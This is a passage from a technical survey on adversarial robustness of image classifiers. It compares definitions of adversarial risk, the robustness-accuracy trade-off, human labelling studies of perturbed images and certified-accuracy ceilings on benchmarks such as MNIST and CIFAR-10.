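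In small experiments, Chowdhury and Urner trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on five synthetic shapes, and similar networks on six standard datasets such as Iris. On one synthetic shape, adaptive augmentation reduced the standard risk from 0.104 to 0.038, while the best fixed radius reduced it to 0.071. On all six standard datasets, adaptive augmentation had the lowest standard risk or tied for it. Its effect on adaptive risk was less consistent, and networks trained without augmentation had lower adaptive risk on the heart disease and Parkinson's datasets. These experiments used $c=2/3$, which is outside the range the theorem covers.

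Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently arrived at almost the same ideal classifier, which they call the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier. They replace the ball around each input $x$ with a robustness region made up of all points that are closer to $x$ than to any point where the other class is at least as probable.

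Suppose negative inputs lie between 0 and 1 and positive inputs between 2 and 3. The ideal boundary is at 1.5, so a fixed budget can be at most 0.5. Chowdhury and Urner's proposal gives an input at 2 a radius of 0.5 and an input at 3 a radius of 1.5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's proposal requires a classifier to give an input at 2 the same label as every point above 1.5, however far away.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their ideal classifier is correct throughout these regions as often as a Bayes classifier is correct on unperturbed inputs. They also prove that no classifier with the same accuracy can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input. A classifier with that accuracy could be robust on larger regions around some inputs, but only by losing part of the region around others.

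They then ask which standard learning methods approach this ideal as the data grow. For this result, they shrink the regions slightly by requiring a point's distance to $x$ to be less than some fraction $\kappa<1$ of its distance to the other class. Voting among the $k$ nearest training examples succeeds if $k$ grows faster than $\log n$ but more slowly than the sample size $n$. For accuracy alone, $k$ can grow arbitrarily slowly. Robustness needs a larger $k$ because the classifier has to be right at every point of a region, so one cluster of noisy labels is enough to make it fail.

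Methods that weight training examples by distance also succeed if the weights fall off quickly enough, as with a Gaussian or exponential curve. Dividing the space into cells and taking a vote in each doesn't work in general, because the adversary can move an input into a cell with no training data.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri say these regions cannot be computed in practice, because doing so requires knowing where data can occur. They tested the theory on synthetic circles with 20% label noise, which limits accuracy to 80%. An exponential weighting approached 80% even when it had to be correct throughout the shrunken regions. A polynomial weighting was also accurate on unperturbed inputs, but became less robust as the regions grew. Each result is an average over three trials of 20 test points, which is enough to show the trend but not to measure it precisely.

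### Do these definitions assume their conclusion?

All of these proposals define robustness in terms of a Bayes classifier or the true label probabilities, and they give that ideal a perfect robustness score. It follows almost immediately that there is no trade-off, as the short proof of Theorem 1 shows. A critic could reasonably object that the definitions remove the trade-off by construction.

The researchers who proposed these definitions largely accept that description and defend building the definitions this way. Suggala and colleagues reply that the usual definition also assumes something, namely that the label stays the same throughout the ball. If two nearby inputs have different true labels, any accurate classifier must change its answer between them. Suggala and colleagues call the resulting trade-off an illusion. Pang and colleagues find it paradoxical that the true label probabilities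 are not optimally robust on data that follow them. Chowdhury and Urner (2022) argue that a robustness requirement should fit the distribution, and their title, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, makes the normative claim explicit.

These replies are convincing when the perturbation changes the right answer, but much less so for the smudged cheque, where the right answer is still the intended amount. In the single-threshold example, an adversary with a budget of 0.1 can change the true rule's answer on 10% of inputs. The true rule's label-preserving and adaptive risks are both 0, but if the original label determines who gets paid, the changed answers are still errors that cost somebody money.

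Another weakness of the adaptive definitions as descriptions of security is that they base their radii on the distances between classes, which need not match an attacker's abilities. Near a boundary, the required radius may be far smaller than the change an attacker can make, while far from any boundary, the classifier has to withstand changes that no attacker could produce. Suggala and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the fixed budget and excluding only the perturbations that change the reference's label.

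Label-preserving risk is still informative despite this objection. The classifier with 10,000 slightly wrong weights is within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy, but its label-preserving risk is about 0.97. Without the trade-off, an accurate and robust classifier is guaranteed to exist, but training may not find it. Pang and colleagues similarly concede that, under their own definition, a trade-off can still appear in networks trained on finite data.

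## What fixes the true label of a perturbed input

A dataset has labels for its original inputs but not for the perturbed inputs an adversary creates from them. Researchers have defined the true label of a perturbed input in four ways: the label drawn with the original input, the label given by a target function that covers every possible input, the most probable label under the data distribution, and the label a person gives after looking at the perturbed input.

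| Source of the true label | Where it exists | How to find it | Risk it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label drawn with the original input | Wherever an adversary can move a labelled input | Read it from the dataset | Constant-in-the-ball |
| Target function | Everywhere, by assumption | Query the function | Error-region |
| Most probable label | Where the data distribution has mass | Estimate it from labelled data | Error-region or label-preserving |
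| Human judgment | At any input a person can inspect | Ask people | Label-preserving |

The drawn label is the easiest to find. It depends on which input was perturbed, so one perturbed input can have two true labels. In the single-threshold example, where the label changes at 0 and the budget is 0.1, an adversary can reach 0.05 from $-0.05$, labeled $-1$, or from 0.1, labeled $+1$.

If the drawn label is the true label, a change of prediction can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Liu points out that if noise changes a model's prediction on more than half of inputs, making the model more accurate on clean inputs makes it less accurate on noisy ones. Suppose there are two labels and the noise flips 60% of predictions, whether they were right or wrong. A model that is 90% accurate on clean inputs is then right on 42% of noisy ones, while a perfect model is right on only 40%.

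A target function gives every input exactly one label, wherever the input came from. In the hallway example, the wiring of the light is such a function, and anyone can query it by flipping a switch and looking at the light. Few practical tasks have a mechanism like this. For images, Diochnos and colleagues suggest that people could serve as the target function, which would make the target function the same as human judgment.

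### Where the data distribution gives no label

The most probable label at $x$ is the one that inputs like $x$ usually have. If no such inputs ever occur, the distribution is compatible with any label at $x$. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build this limitation into their definitions. Their ground-truth classifier $g$ must predict a most probable label on the feature support, which is the set of inputs the distribution can produce, but the distribution doesn't constrain $g$ anywhere else. They interpret $g$ as the way a human would classify the data, and they allow it a third value, 0, for inputs that belong to neither class.

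Their example is a classifier that tells pandas from wombats. A photograph of a panda belongs to the support. An image of pure noise doesn't, and $g$ gives it the value 0. If we add a little of the noise to the photograph, the result is no longer a photograph, so it also lies outside the support. But a person would still call it a panda, so $g$ labels it a panda. Their definition of an adversarial example is the one used in label-preserving risk, with $g$ as the reference, except that it excludes inputs where $g$ is 0.

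Whether a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples then depends on how much of the space the data cover. Petersen and Zech say that a distribution exhausts the domain if every possible input either belongs to the support or has the ground-truth value 0. Their four cases are:

| | Distribution exhausts the domain | Distribution does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | No adversarial examples | Possible outside the support |
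| Any other classifier | Possible inside the support | Possible inside and outside the support |

A Bayes classifier agrees with $g$ on the support, assuming that no labels tie. If the support is the whole domain, the adversary can't find an input where they disagree. A less accurate classifier has adversarial examples inside the support if some inputs that it gets right lie close to inputs of the same class that it gets wrong. But if a class consists of two distant clusters and the classifier mislabels all of one and none of the other, a small change can't take an input of that class from a correct answer to a wrong one.

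Photographs belong in the right-hand column, as the perturbed panda shows, and there even a perfectly accurate classifier can be fragile. A simplified version of one of Petersen and Zech's constructions shows why. Suppose inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ in the plane, but the data lie only on the horizontal axis, with $x_1$ uniform on $[-1,1]$. The label is the sign of $x_1$. We compare three rules that fit these data perfectly: the sign of $x_1$, the sign of $x_1+9x_2$ and the sign of $x_1-9x_2$.

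With a budget of 0.12, an adversary can move any input far enough up or down to make the last two rules disagree. If either of them is the truth, it has an error-region risk of 0 and the other has a risk of 1. No amount of data from the axis can show which is right. (The strings whose first two bits always agree had the same problem.)

The drawn labels favour the sign of $x_1$ over the other two rules. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is 0.12, while the others each have a risk of 1. Copying the label of the nearest data, as Chowdhury and Urner do, also selects the sign of $x_1$. But preferring a rule because it is stable or extends the nearest labels requires an assumption about the world beyond the data.

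Even inside the support, changing the label of a single point is consistent with the distribution, as in the single-threshold example. Petersen and Zech acknowledge in a footnote that conditional probabilities fix $g$ only at almost every input. The guarantee for Bayes classifiers on exhaustive distributions needs agreement at every input, which requires a further assumption, such as label probabilities that vary continuously.

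These gaps matter because attacks may produce inputs that fall in them. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface near which natural images are thought to lie. If so, many of the disputed inputs have no most probable label.

### Asking for labels, and computing the risk

Gourdeau and colleagues suggest membership queries for evaluating error-region risk. For bit strings, the learner can in principle query every string in a ball. With 100 bits and a budget of two flips, each ball contains 5,051 strings. To check constant-in-the-ball risk, the learner runs the classifier on the same strings but needs no membership queries.

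A ball of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points, so queries may not be enough to determine the loss. Gourdeau and colleagues first consider an easier version in which all the coordinates are rational. A program can list the rational points in a ball and compare the classifier with the target function at each. It eventually finds a disagreement if one exists but otherwise runs forever, and no general procedure can tell in advance which will happen. In computability theory, such a loss is called recursively enumerable but not recursive.

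Bubeck and colleagues proved that minimising the robust loss on a sample of feasible size is enough for robust learning. Gourdeau and colleagues object that a learner can't even compute the error-region loss on the sample, because that would require enumerating the reals, which no program can do. They add that it is also unclear how to evaluate constant-in-the-ball risk over the reals, so the problem isn't specific to their preferred definition.

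Extra assumptions can make the calculation finite. Gourdeau and colleagues mention large margins and Lipschitz functions, whose values can't change faster than some fixed rate. Petersen and Zech give a simple certificate based on the Lipschitz assumption. Suppose a network predicts the sign of its score, and the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the score at $x$ has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least $s$, the prediction stays the same at every distance from $x$ below $s/L$. For example, if the score is 2 and the maximum rate is 10, the prediction can't change at distances below 0.2.

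Such a certificate needs only the label at $x$. It rules out constant-in-the-ball errors, and therefore label-preserving errors. To rule out error-region errors, we also need to know that the target function is constant throughout the ball, and we cannot establish that from any property of the network.

The lack of a general procedure is a bigger problem for using error-region risk as a benchmark than for using it as a definition, because researchers can still prove bounds on it.

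### People as the reference

People can judge many inputs that the data distribution doesn't cover, such as images that no camera would produce, but their answer may still be "I do not know". Diochnos and colleagues cite images designed to confuse people who have little time to look, and compare such cases to models of learning in which the teacher may decline to answer.

If the true label of an input is "neither", a classifier that can only answer "panda" or "wombat" is always wrong there. Under error-region risk, every such classifier therefore fails on any input whose ball contains a nonsense image. Petersen and Zech avoid this by requiring the original and the perturbed input to have the same nonzero label.

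People also may not choose the most probable label on ordinary inputs. Suggala and colleagues assume that they do, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If that is the reason, human judgment and the most probable label are different standards even for unperturbed inputs.

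Human judgment enters constant-in-the-ball risk as well, through the choice of ball. Tsipras and colleagues expect people to be invariant to the small pixel changes that researchers usually allow, and they say that the set of allowed changes encodes a prior about human perception. For some of their illustrations they used much larger budgets, which they say could truly change the class of an image. (The next section covers studies that asked people.)

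### The Tsipras distribution as a test case

The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues used to prove a trade-off shows how much depends on these choices. The labels $-1$ and $+1$ are equally common. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, which equals the label $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, independent normal variables with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. We take $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the smallest value for which they state that averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy.

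The adversary in their proof shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ against the label and leaves the strong feature alone. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03, so each feature moves by only 0.06 standard deviations. The perturbed input stays in the support, because the weak features can take any value. The distribution therefore does give it a most probable label, which we can work out from the log-odds:

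$$\ln\frac{\Pr[y=+1\mid x]}{\Pr[y=-1\mid x]}=x_1\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+2\eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i.$$

The strong feature contributes $+2.94$ or $-2.94$. For a positive input, the weak features together contribute $2d\eta^2=18$ on average, with a standard deviation of $2\eta\sqrt d=6$. The attack subtracts $4d\eta^2=36$, so their average contribution becomes $-18$, with the same standard deviation.

If the strong feature is right, the total after the attack averages about $-15.06$, which is 2.5 standard deviations below zero. At that average, the odds in favour of $-1$ are about 3.5 million to one. The attack leaves the drawn label at $+1$ but changes the most probable label for 99.4% of inputs, and this share is the same whether the strong feature is right or wrong. A larger $\eta$ would make the change even more certain.

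We compare the Bayes classifier with one that uses only the strong feature. The adversary may shift each weak feature by up to $2\eta$ in either direction.

| | Bayes classifier | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial risk, drawn label as truth | 0.994 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial risk, most probable label as truth | 0 | 0.994 |
| Adversarial risk, judgment of a person who notices only the strong feature as truth | 0.994 | 0 |

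If the true label of a perturbed input is the label drawn with the original input, the adversarial risk is constant-in-the-ball risk, and there is a severe trade-off between robustness and accuracy. If the true label is instead the most probable label at the perturbed input, the Bayes classifier minimises both standard and adversarial risk, so the trade-off disappears. It returns if the true label is the judgment of someone who can't perceive the weak features. The same input can occur with either label here, so there is no target function unless we use one of the other standards as the target function.

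Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with standard risk at most $\delta$ has robust accuracy at most $19\delta$ when the budget is $2\eta$ or more. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unperturbed inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack. The proof works because attacked inputs look like ordinary inputs from the other class. After the attack, a positive input with a correct strong feature has $x_1=+1$ and weak features with mean $-\eta$, which is exactly the distribution of unperturbed negative inputs whose strong feature is wrong.

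A classifier that answers $+1$ to the attacked inputs must therefore answer $+1$ equally often to those negative inputs, where it is wrong. They make up 5% of the negative class, and the same holds with the classes swapped. If the classifier's standard risk is at most $\delta$, it can be wrong on at most a share $20\delta$ of such inputs, so it can resist the attack on at most that share of inputs with a correct strong feature. Those are 95% of all inputs, which gives $19\delta$. (Including the other 5% doesn't raise the bound.)

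Tsipras and colleagues call the trade-off an inherent trait of the data distribution, because even a Bayes classifier, which knows the full distribution, isn't robust. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) also calls the trade-off fundamental, and presents a variation in which the Bayes classifier has a standard accuracy of 94.4% and a robust alternative has 88.0%. Both are right that more data wouldn't help, but the table shows that the trade-off depends on the choice of true label for perturbed inputs as well as on the distribution.

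### Recovering a hidden fact or judging the input as it stands

The argument for keeping the drawn label is the same as for the smudged cheque, where the customer had already settled the amount. Tsipras and colleagues draw the label first and then generate the features from it, so changing the features afterwards can't change the label. An adversary who shifts the weak features by only $\eta$, half the budget above, gives them a mean of zero in both classes, which makes them useless. No classifier can then predict the label with an error rate below 5%. Someone who expects tampering has good reason to rely on the strong feature alone and accept lower accuracy on untampered inputs.

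The argument for using the most probable label is that an input should get the same label however it was produced. Suppose a perturbed input has a strong feature of $+1$ and weak features that point to $-1$. Its features don't distinguish it from a typical negative input whose strong feature happens to have the wrong sign, and when such inputs arise naturally, $-1$ is almost always correct.

We can't use data from the distribution to decide between these readings. We would get the same joint distribution of features and labels if we drew the features first and then drew the label from its conditional distribution given those features. In that case, someone who changes the features before the label is drawn also changes how likely each label is.

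The true label of a perturbed input depends on what the perturbation does in the world, and so does the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Suppose a lender predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, using one strong indicator and thousands of weak ones. An applicant who falsifies the weak indicators is no more likely to repay, but one who actually changes those circumstances may be. Both could submit identical forms, and the lender's records of past honest applicants would be the same in either case. The lender should judge its prediction against the original label for the first applicant and against the new form's most probable label for the second.

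This re-reading doesn't automatically apply to images. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while robustly trained ones ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Training on more of the weakly correlated pixels improved standard accuracy and reduced robustness. But pixels aren't independent normal variables, and an altered digit may lie outside the support of the data distribution, where no label is most probable. Its true label would then have to be either the original label or whatever people see in the altered image.

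## Do benchmark perturbations change the true label

Several research teams have shown people altered images and asked them what they see. If people label photographs correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes their labels, the four adversarial risks are nearly equal for any accurate classifier, and the margin condition holds. How often perturbations change people's labels depends on the dataset, the norm and the budget.

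### Images designed to mislead people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran three online experiments with 399 participants in the United States. Each participant assigned one of ten labels to each of 25 images. Some saw only unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a network, and the rest saw images altered to fool both the network and people.

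One experiment used the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much each changes. A member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. The other two experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs each, altered by an automated attack. Sharif and colleagues steered the attack towards images that kept the structure of the original in one experiment and lost it in the other. The table shows how often participants chose the original label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

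| Dataset and budget | Participants | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_0$, under 5% of pixels on average | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The edited digits had clearly become different digits. The participants' majority vote never matched the original label, and they rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, against 4.47 for unaltered digits. For photographs altered within the $\ell_\infty$ budget, confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04. Many of those photographs had probably become hard to recognise rather than clear pictures of something else.

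The $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 for photographs is more than three times the leaderboard budget of 8/255, and the $\ell_2$ budget of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard budget of 0.5. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower budgets. Their $\ell_2$ results also show that a ball can contain images that mislead people even if an attack on a network doesn't find them.

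Norms also match poorly with what people notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which neither pixel norms nor several more elaborate measures matched the point at which people just notice a difference. However, people can notice a change to an image without changing the label they give it.

### Changing the digit without changing the prediction

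An ordinary adversarial example changes a network's answer but not the true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to an image that alter the label people give it but not the network's answer. The network's answer to such an image counts as correct under constant-in-the-ball risk but wrong under error-region risk.

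Tramèr and colleagues' automated attack starts from an MNIST test digit and searches the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it moves every pixel as far towards the matching image as the budget allows. Under $\ell_0$, it changes only the groups of pixels that seem to matter for the new digit. The team made 100 images with each attack, and one member altered another 50 test digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image chose the same new digit.

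| Change to the image | Share of labels changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| $\ell_0$, typically about 25 pixels | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4, automated | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for MNIST is 0.3, so benchmark perturbations can change the true label of at least a fifth of these digits, if we take human labels as the truth. The real share could be much higher, because at a budget of 0.4, a person with an image editor changed more than twice as many labels as the automated attack did.

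Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that is proven to give the original label throughout the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.4 for 87% of test digits, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is at most 13%. On the 100 automated images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, so its error-region risk is around 88% if people's labels are the true ones. Even though the proof is correct, the network is robust on most digits by the first definition and on few by the second.

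Networks trained to be robust did worse than an ordinary network on images whose true label had changed. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. The sets of images were small, but agreement also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues increased the budget used in training. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already found the same pattern.

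A network can learn to ignore changes that people find decisive. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is possible on MNIST because its digits are centred, straightened and cleaned. In such data, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel can't destroy that clue. A network can rely on it and still score well against the original labels.

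They illustrate this with a simple model in which the true label is the sign of a feature that always equals $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, so a budget just above 0.5 is enough to change the label. A second feature equals $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label in, say, 95% of the collected data. At a budget of 0.99, a classifier that uses only the second feature has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 5%. Its error-region risk is 100%, because the adversary can always flip the first feature and leave the second alone.

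A smaller budget would avoid some label changes, but it would also exclude label-preserving changes that a classifier should withstand. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every image of a class is closer to every other image of that class than to any image of another class. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given an aligned distance and one labeled example per class, we could classify any image by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could construct an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

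For photographs, ordinary norms are a poor guide to whether the true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite earlier work in which an $\ell_\infty$ change of 16/255, four times the leaderboard budget for ImageNet, made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

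### CIFAR-10 at the leaderboard budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined CIFAR-10 images perturbed within the usual budget, 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Their best network had a standard accuracy of 93.68%. Under AutoAttack its accuracy was 73.71%, a record at the time, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

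Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI that can also process images, did the same. The three people then labelled the original versions.

On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images that fooled the network, roughly 25 percentage points fewer than for the same images before the attack. GPT-4 gave it to 44%. If people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that didn't fool the network, as Bartoldson and colleagues assume, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%.

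The attack does not cause all of the remaining error. If people's accuracy was 25 points higher before the attack, they still mislabelled about 11% of the unattacked images, or around 300. Those images are 3% of the test set, so the attack adds only about 6.5 points to their error as a share of the test set.

Bartoldson and colleagues also checked the attacked images one by one, counting an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, both might label an attacked horse as a dog. The remaining invalid images didn't clearly show anything.

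The definitions treat these images differently. The network's answer for the horse that now looks like a dog is wrong if we keep the original label, but right if we use people's judgment of the altered image. Such images make up about 2.8% of the test set. Label-preserving risk excludes them and the images that no longer show anything recognisable.

These figures are rough because only three people, all from the research team, labelled the images. They knew the images had been attacked, and they saw the attacked versions before the originals, which may have made the originals easier to recognise. The share of invalid images also depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones. As networks improve, more of the images they still misclassify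 could therefore be ones that people can't classify either.

### Does human accuracy set a limit for networks?

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality and fitted curves to the results. With perfect artificial images and unlimited computing power, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. They connect this limit to human accuracy, which is also near 90%, and conclude that perfect robustness is impossible.

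The match between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. The team fitted two curves that predict loss and level off at a limit. Their formula for converting loss to accuracy gives a limit of 89.8% for one curve and 86.8% for the other. Both curves also extend far beyond any network yet trained. The team estimates that reaching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over $10^{21}$ for their best network.

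The argument also has a logical gap, because a benchmark scores answers against the original label, and a network may be able to recover that label when people can't. The certified MNIST network did this on images altered by up to 0.4. Under the original-label definition, an error is unavoidable only if the adversary can turn inputs from different classes into the same image. If an attacked image of a horse looks like a dog, the adversary can't necessarily produce that same image from a real picture of a dog.

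Measured distances between classes suggest that such collisions are rare. The zero transport bounds for CIFAR-10 mean that no sampled cat was within 80/255 of a sampled dog in $\ell_\infty$, ten times the leaderboard budget, although the whole population may include closer pairs. But these distances don't show that people would give a perturbed image the same label. The MNIST bounds were also almost always zero at a budget of 0.3, where Tramèr and colleagues changed which digit people saw. Tidy datasets contain few of the in-between shapes that a person can still read, so the altered digits were closer to the originals than any real digit of another class was.

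### A ceiling based on uncertain labels

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) try to explain why certified robust accuracy has improved so slowly. This is the share of test inputs for which a proof rules out any error in the ball around the input. Without attacking any images, they derive an upper bound on it from the uncertainty of the labels. For example, a photograph that looks like a cat might show a dog from behind.

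They first estimate how likely each class is to produce each possible image. Then they spread each input's probability, together with its label, evenly over the ball around that input. Points near a boundary between classes receive labels from both sides, so their labels become uncertain. In the single-threshold example with a budget of 0.1, the point 0.05 gets three quarters of its labels from positive inputs and one quarter from negative ones.

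Zhang and Sun prove that this smoothing never lowers the Bayes risk. In the single-threshold example, it raises the Bayes risk from 0 to 0.025, but every classifier there has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1. The smoothed Bayes risk alone is a weak lower bound on adversarial risk because smoothing averages over the ball, while the adversary chooses the worst point in it.

They therefore add a step in which they give each point its most probable label after smoothing and count a point as a failure if its ball contains more than one of these labels. At all other points, they count only the remaining uncertainty about the label. The ceiling is one minus the total. In the single-threshold example, the points within 0.1 of zero fail, which gives the correct minimum risk of 0.1.

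For CIFAR-10, the ceiling was 67.49% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. Zhang and Sun's network had a certified accuracy of 60.12%, and the best earlier results had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. They also tested their method on Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents whose probabilities are known. The ceiling there was 85.72% at a budget of 0.15, and a trained network reached 84.24%.

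All of these results are below the ceilings, but this is a weak test because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy. A network can be robust on an input without anyone being able to prove it. Bartoldson and colleagues' network provides a harder test. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and any network that is correct throughout that ball is also correct throughout the smaller ball of radius 2/255. AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so this doesn't strictly refute the ceiling. But the ceiling can hold only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples within a quarter of its budget for more than 6% of the test images.

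The estimate of label probabilities is a likely source of error. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a bump of probability around each training image and adds up the bumps. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the training set has only 5,000 images per class. Widening the bumps can take the classes from barely overlapping to overlapping a great deal, which lowers the ceiling.

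Zhang and Sun used another method to estimate the Bayes risk of the original data, and got values between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. These values seem too high for CIFAR-10's own labels, because the ordinary reference network in *VanillaBench* has an error of only 0.56%. They might describe disagreement among individual annotators. Zhang and Sun point out that more than a third of CIFAR-10 images received differing labels when people relabelled them. But even when annotators disagree about an image, the majority can still choose the benchmark's label.

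The ceiling can be too low even if the probabilities are exact. Suppose there are only two inputs, a negative one at $-1$ and a positive one at $+1$, and the budget is 0.9. The balls around them don't touch, so a classifier that switches at 0 is perfectly robust. Spreading the inputs over their balls gives one interval from $-1.9$ to $-0.1$ and another from $0.1$ to $1.9$, with no conflict between labels. But the formula also requires the classifier to be robust at the spread-out points, which in effect lets the adversary move twice. The point 0.5, for instance, counts as a failure because it is within 0.9 of $-0.1$, which has the opposite label. All the spread-out points between $-0.8$ and $0.8$ fail for the same reason. They carry 39% of the probability, so the formula gives a ceiling of 61% when the correct value is 100%.

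Zhang and Sun also derive a stricter ceiling, under which a classifier fails on any input whose label is at all uncertain. If 90% of people call an image a cat, answering "cat" still counts as a complete failure. On the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, this rule would put the ceiling below 67% even without an adversary. Uncertainty about labels does limit robust accuracy, but it doesn't follow that the limit is near 67%.

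### How much of the accuracy gap changed labels can explain

On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 93.68% to 73.71%, a loss of 20 percentage points. Invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, so they could explain at most about 36% of the loss, and only if the network had labelled all of them correctly before the attack. Images that people and the network assign to the same new class could explain at most about 14%.

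That leaves a loss of at least 12.7 points on attacked images that people could still recognise by the study's standard. On the valid images alone, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, while average human accuracy rises to 96.46%. This comparison favours people, because the attack targeted the network.

These figures may overstate how many errors label-preserving risk would exclude. Bartoldson and colleagues drop an image from the benchmark if the attacked version is invalid. But a smaller perturbation of the same image might fool the network while leaving the picture recognisable, and that failure should still count.

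The study could miss errors that count toward error-region risk. AutoAttack searches for images on which the network's answer differs from the original label, not for images that people would relabel while the network's answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues found many images of the second kind on MNIST by looking for them directly. Some of the 7,371 images on which Bartoldson and colleagues' network withstood the attack could also have such an image in their ball, so 7.3% isn't an upper limit on how often the true label changes at 8/255.

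The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 *VanillaBench* comparison has about 75% robust accuracy, only slightly above the 2024 figure. If the attack made the same share of its images invalid, those images could explain at most 40% of its 18-point loss. On ImageNet, Swin-B loses 26 points under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is a larger loss than the CIFAR-10 network's at half the perturbation budget. The CIFAR-10 estimate may not hold for these larger photographs, and Bartoldson and colleagues say that the effect of invalid images on other benchmarks needs further study.

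Robust networks also make more errors on unperturbed images, by 4.8 to 7.8 points in *VanillaBench*'s matched pairs at 8/255. Scoring altered images against outdated labels can't directly cause these errors, because these images are unaltered. Changed labels could contribute only through training, if an attack makes a horse look like a dog and the network still has to learn to label it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues show one such image, produced by the weaker attack used in training, but they didn't measure how common these images are or how much they reduce accuracy.

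If people's labels were those of a suitable Bayes classifier and changed within the ball for 7.3% of inputs, then by Chowdhury and Urner's theorem, maximal robustness could lower standard accuracy by at most 7.3 points. A drop of that size would account for most of the observed loss. But if the classes are as far apart as the sampled photographs suggest, a Bayes classifier could keep the original label throughout almost every ball, and robustness would require almost no loss of accuracy. The observed loss would then have to come from limited data, the choice of network or the training method.
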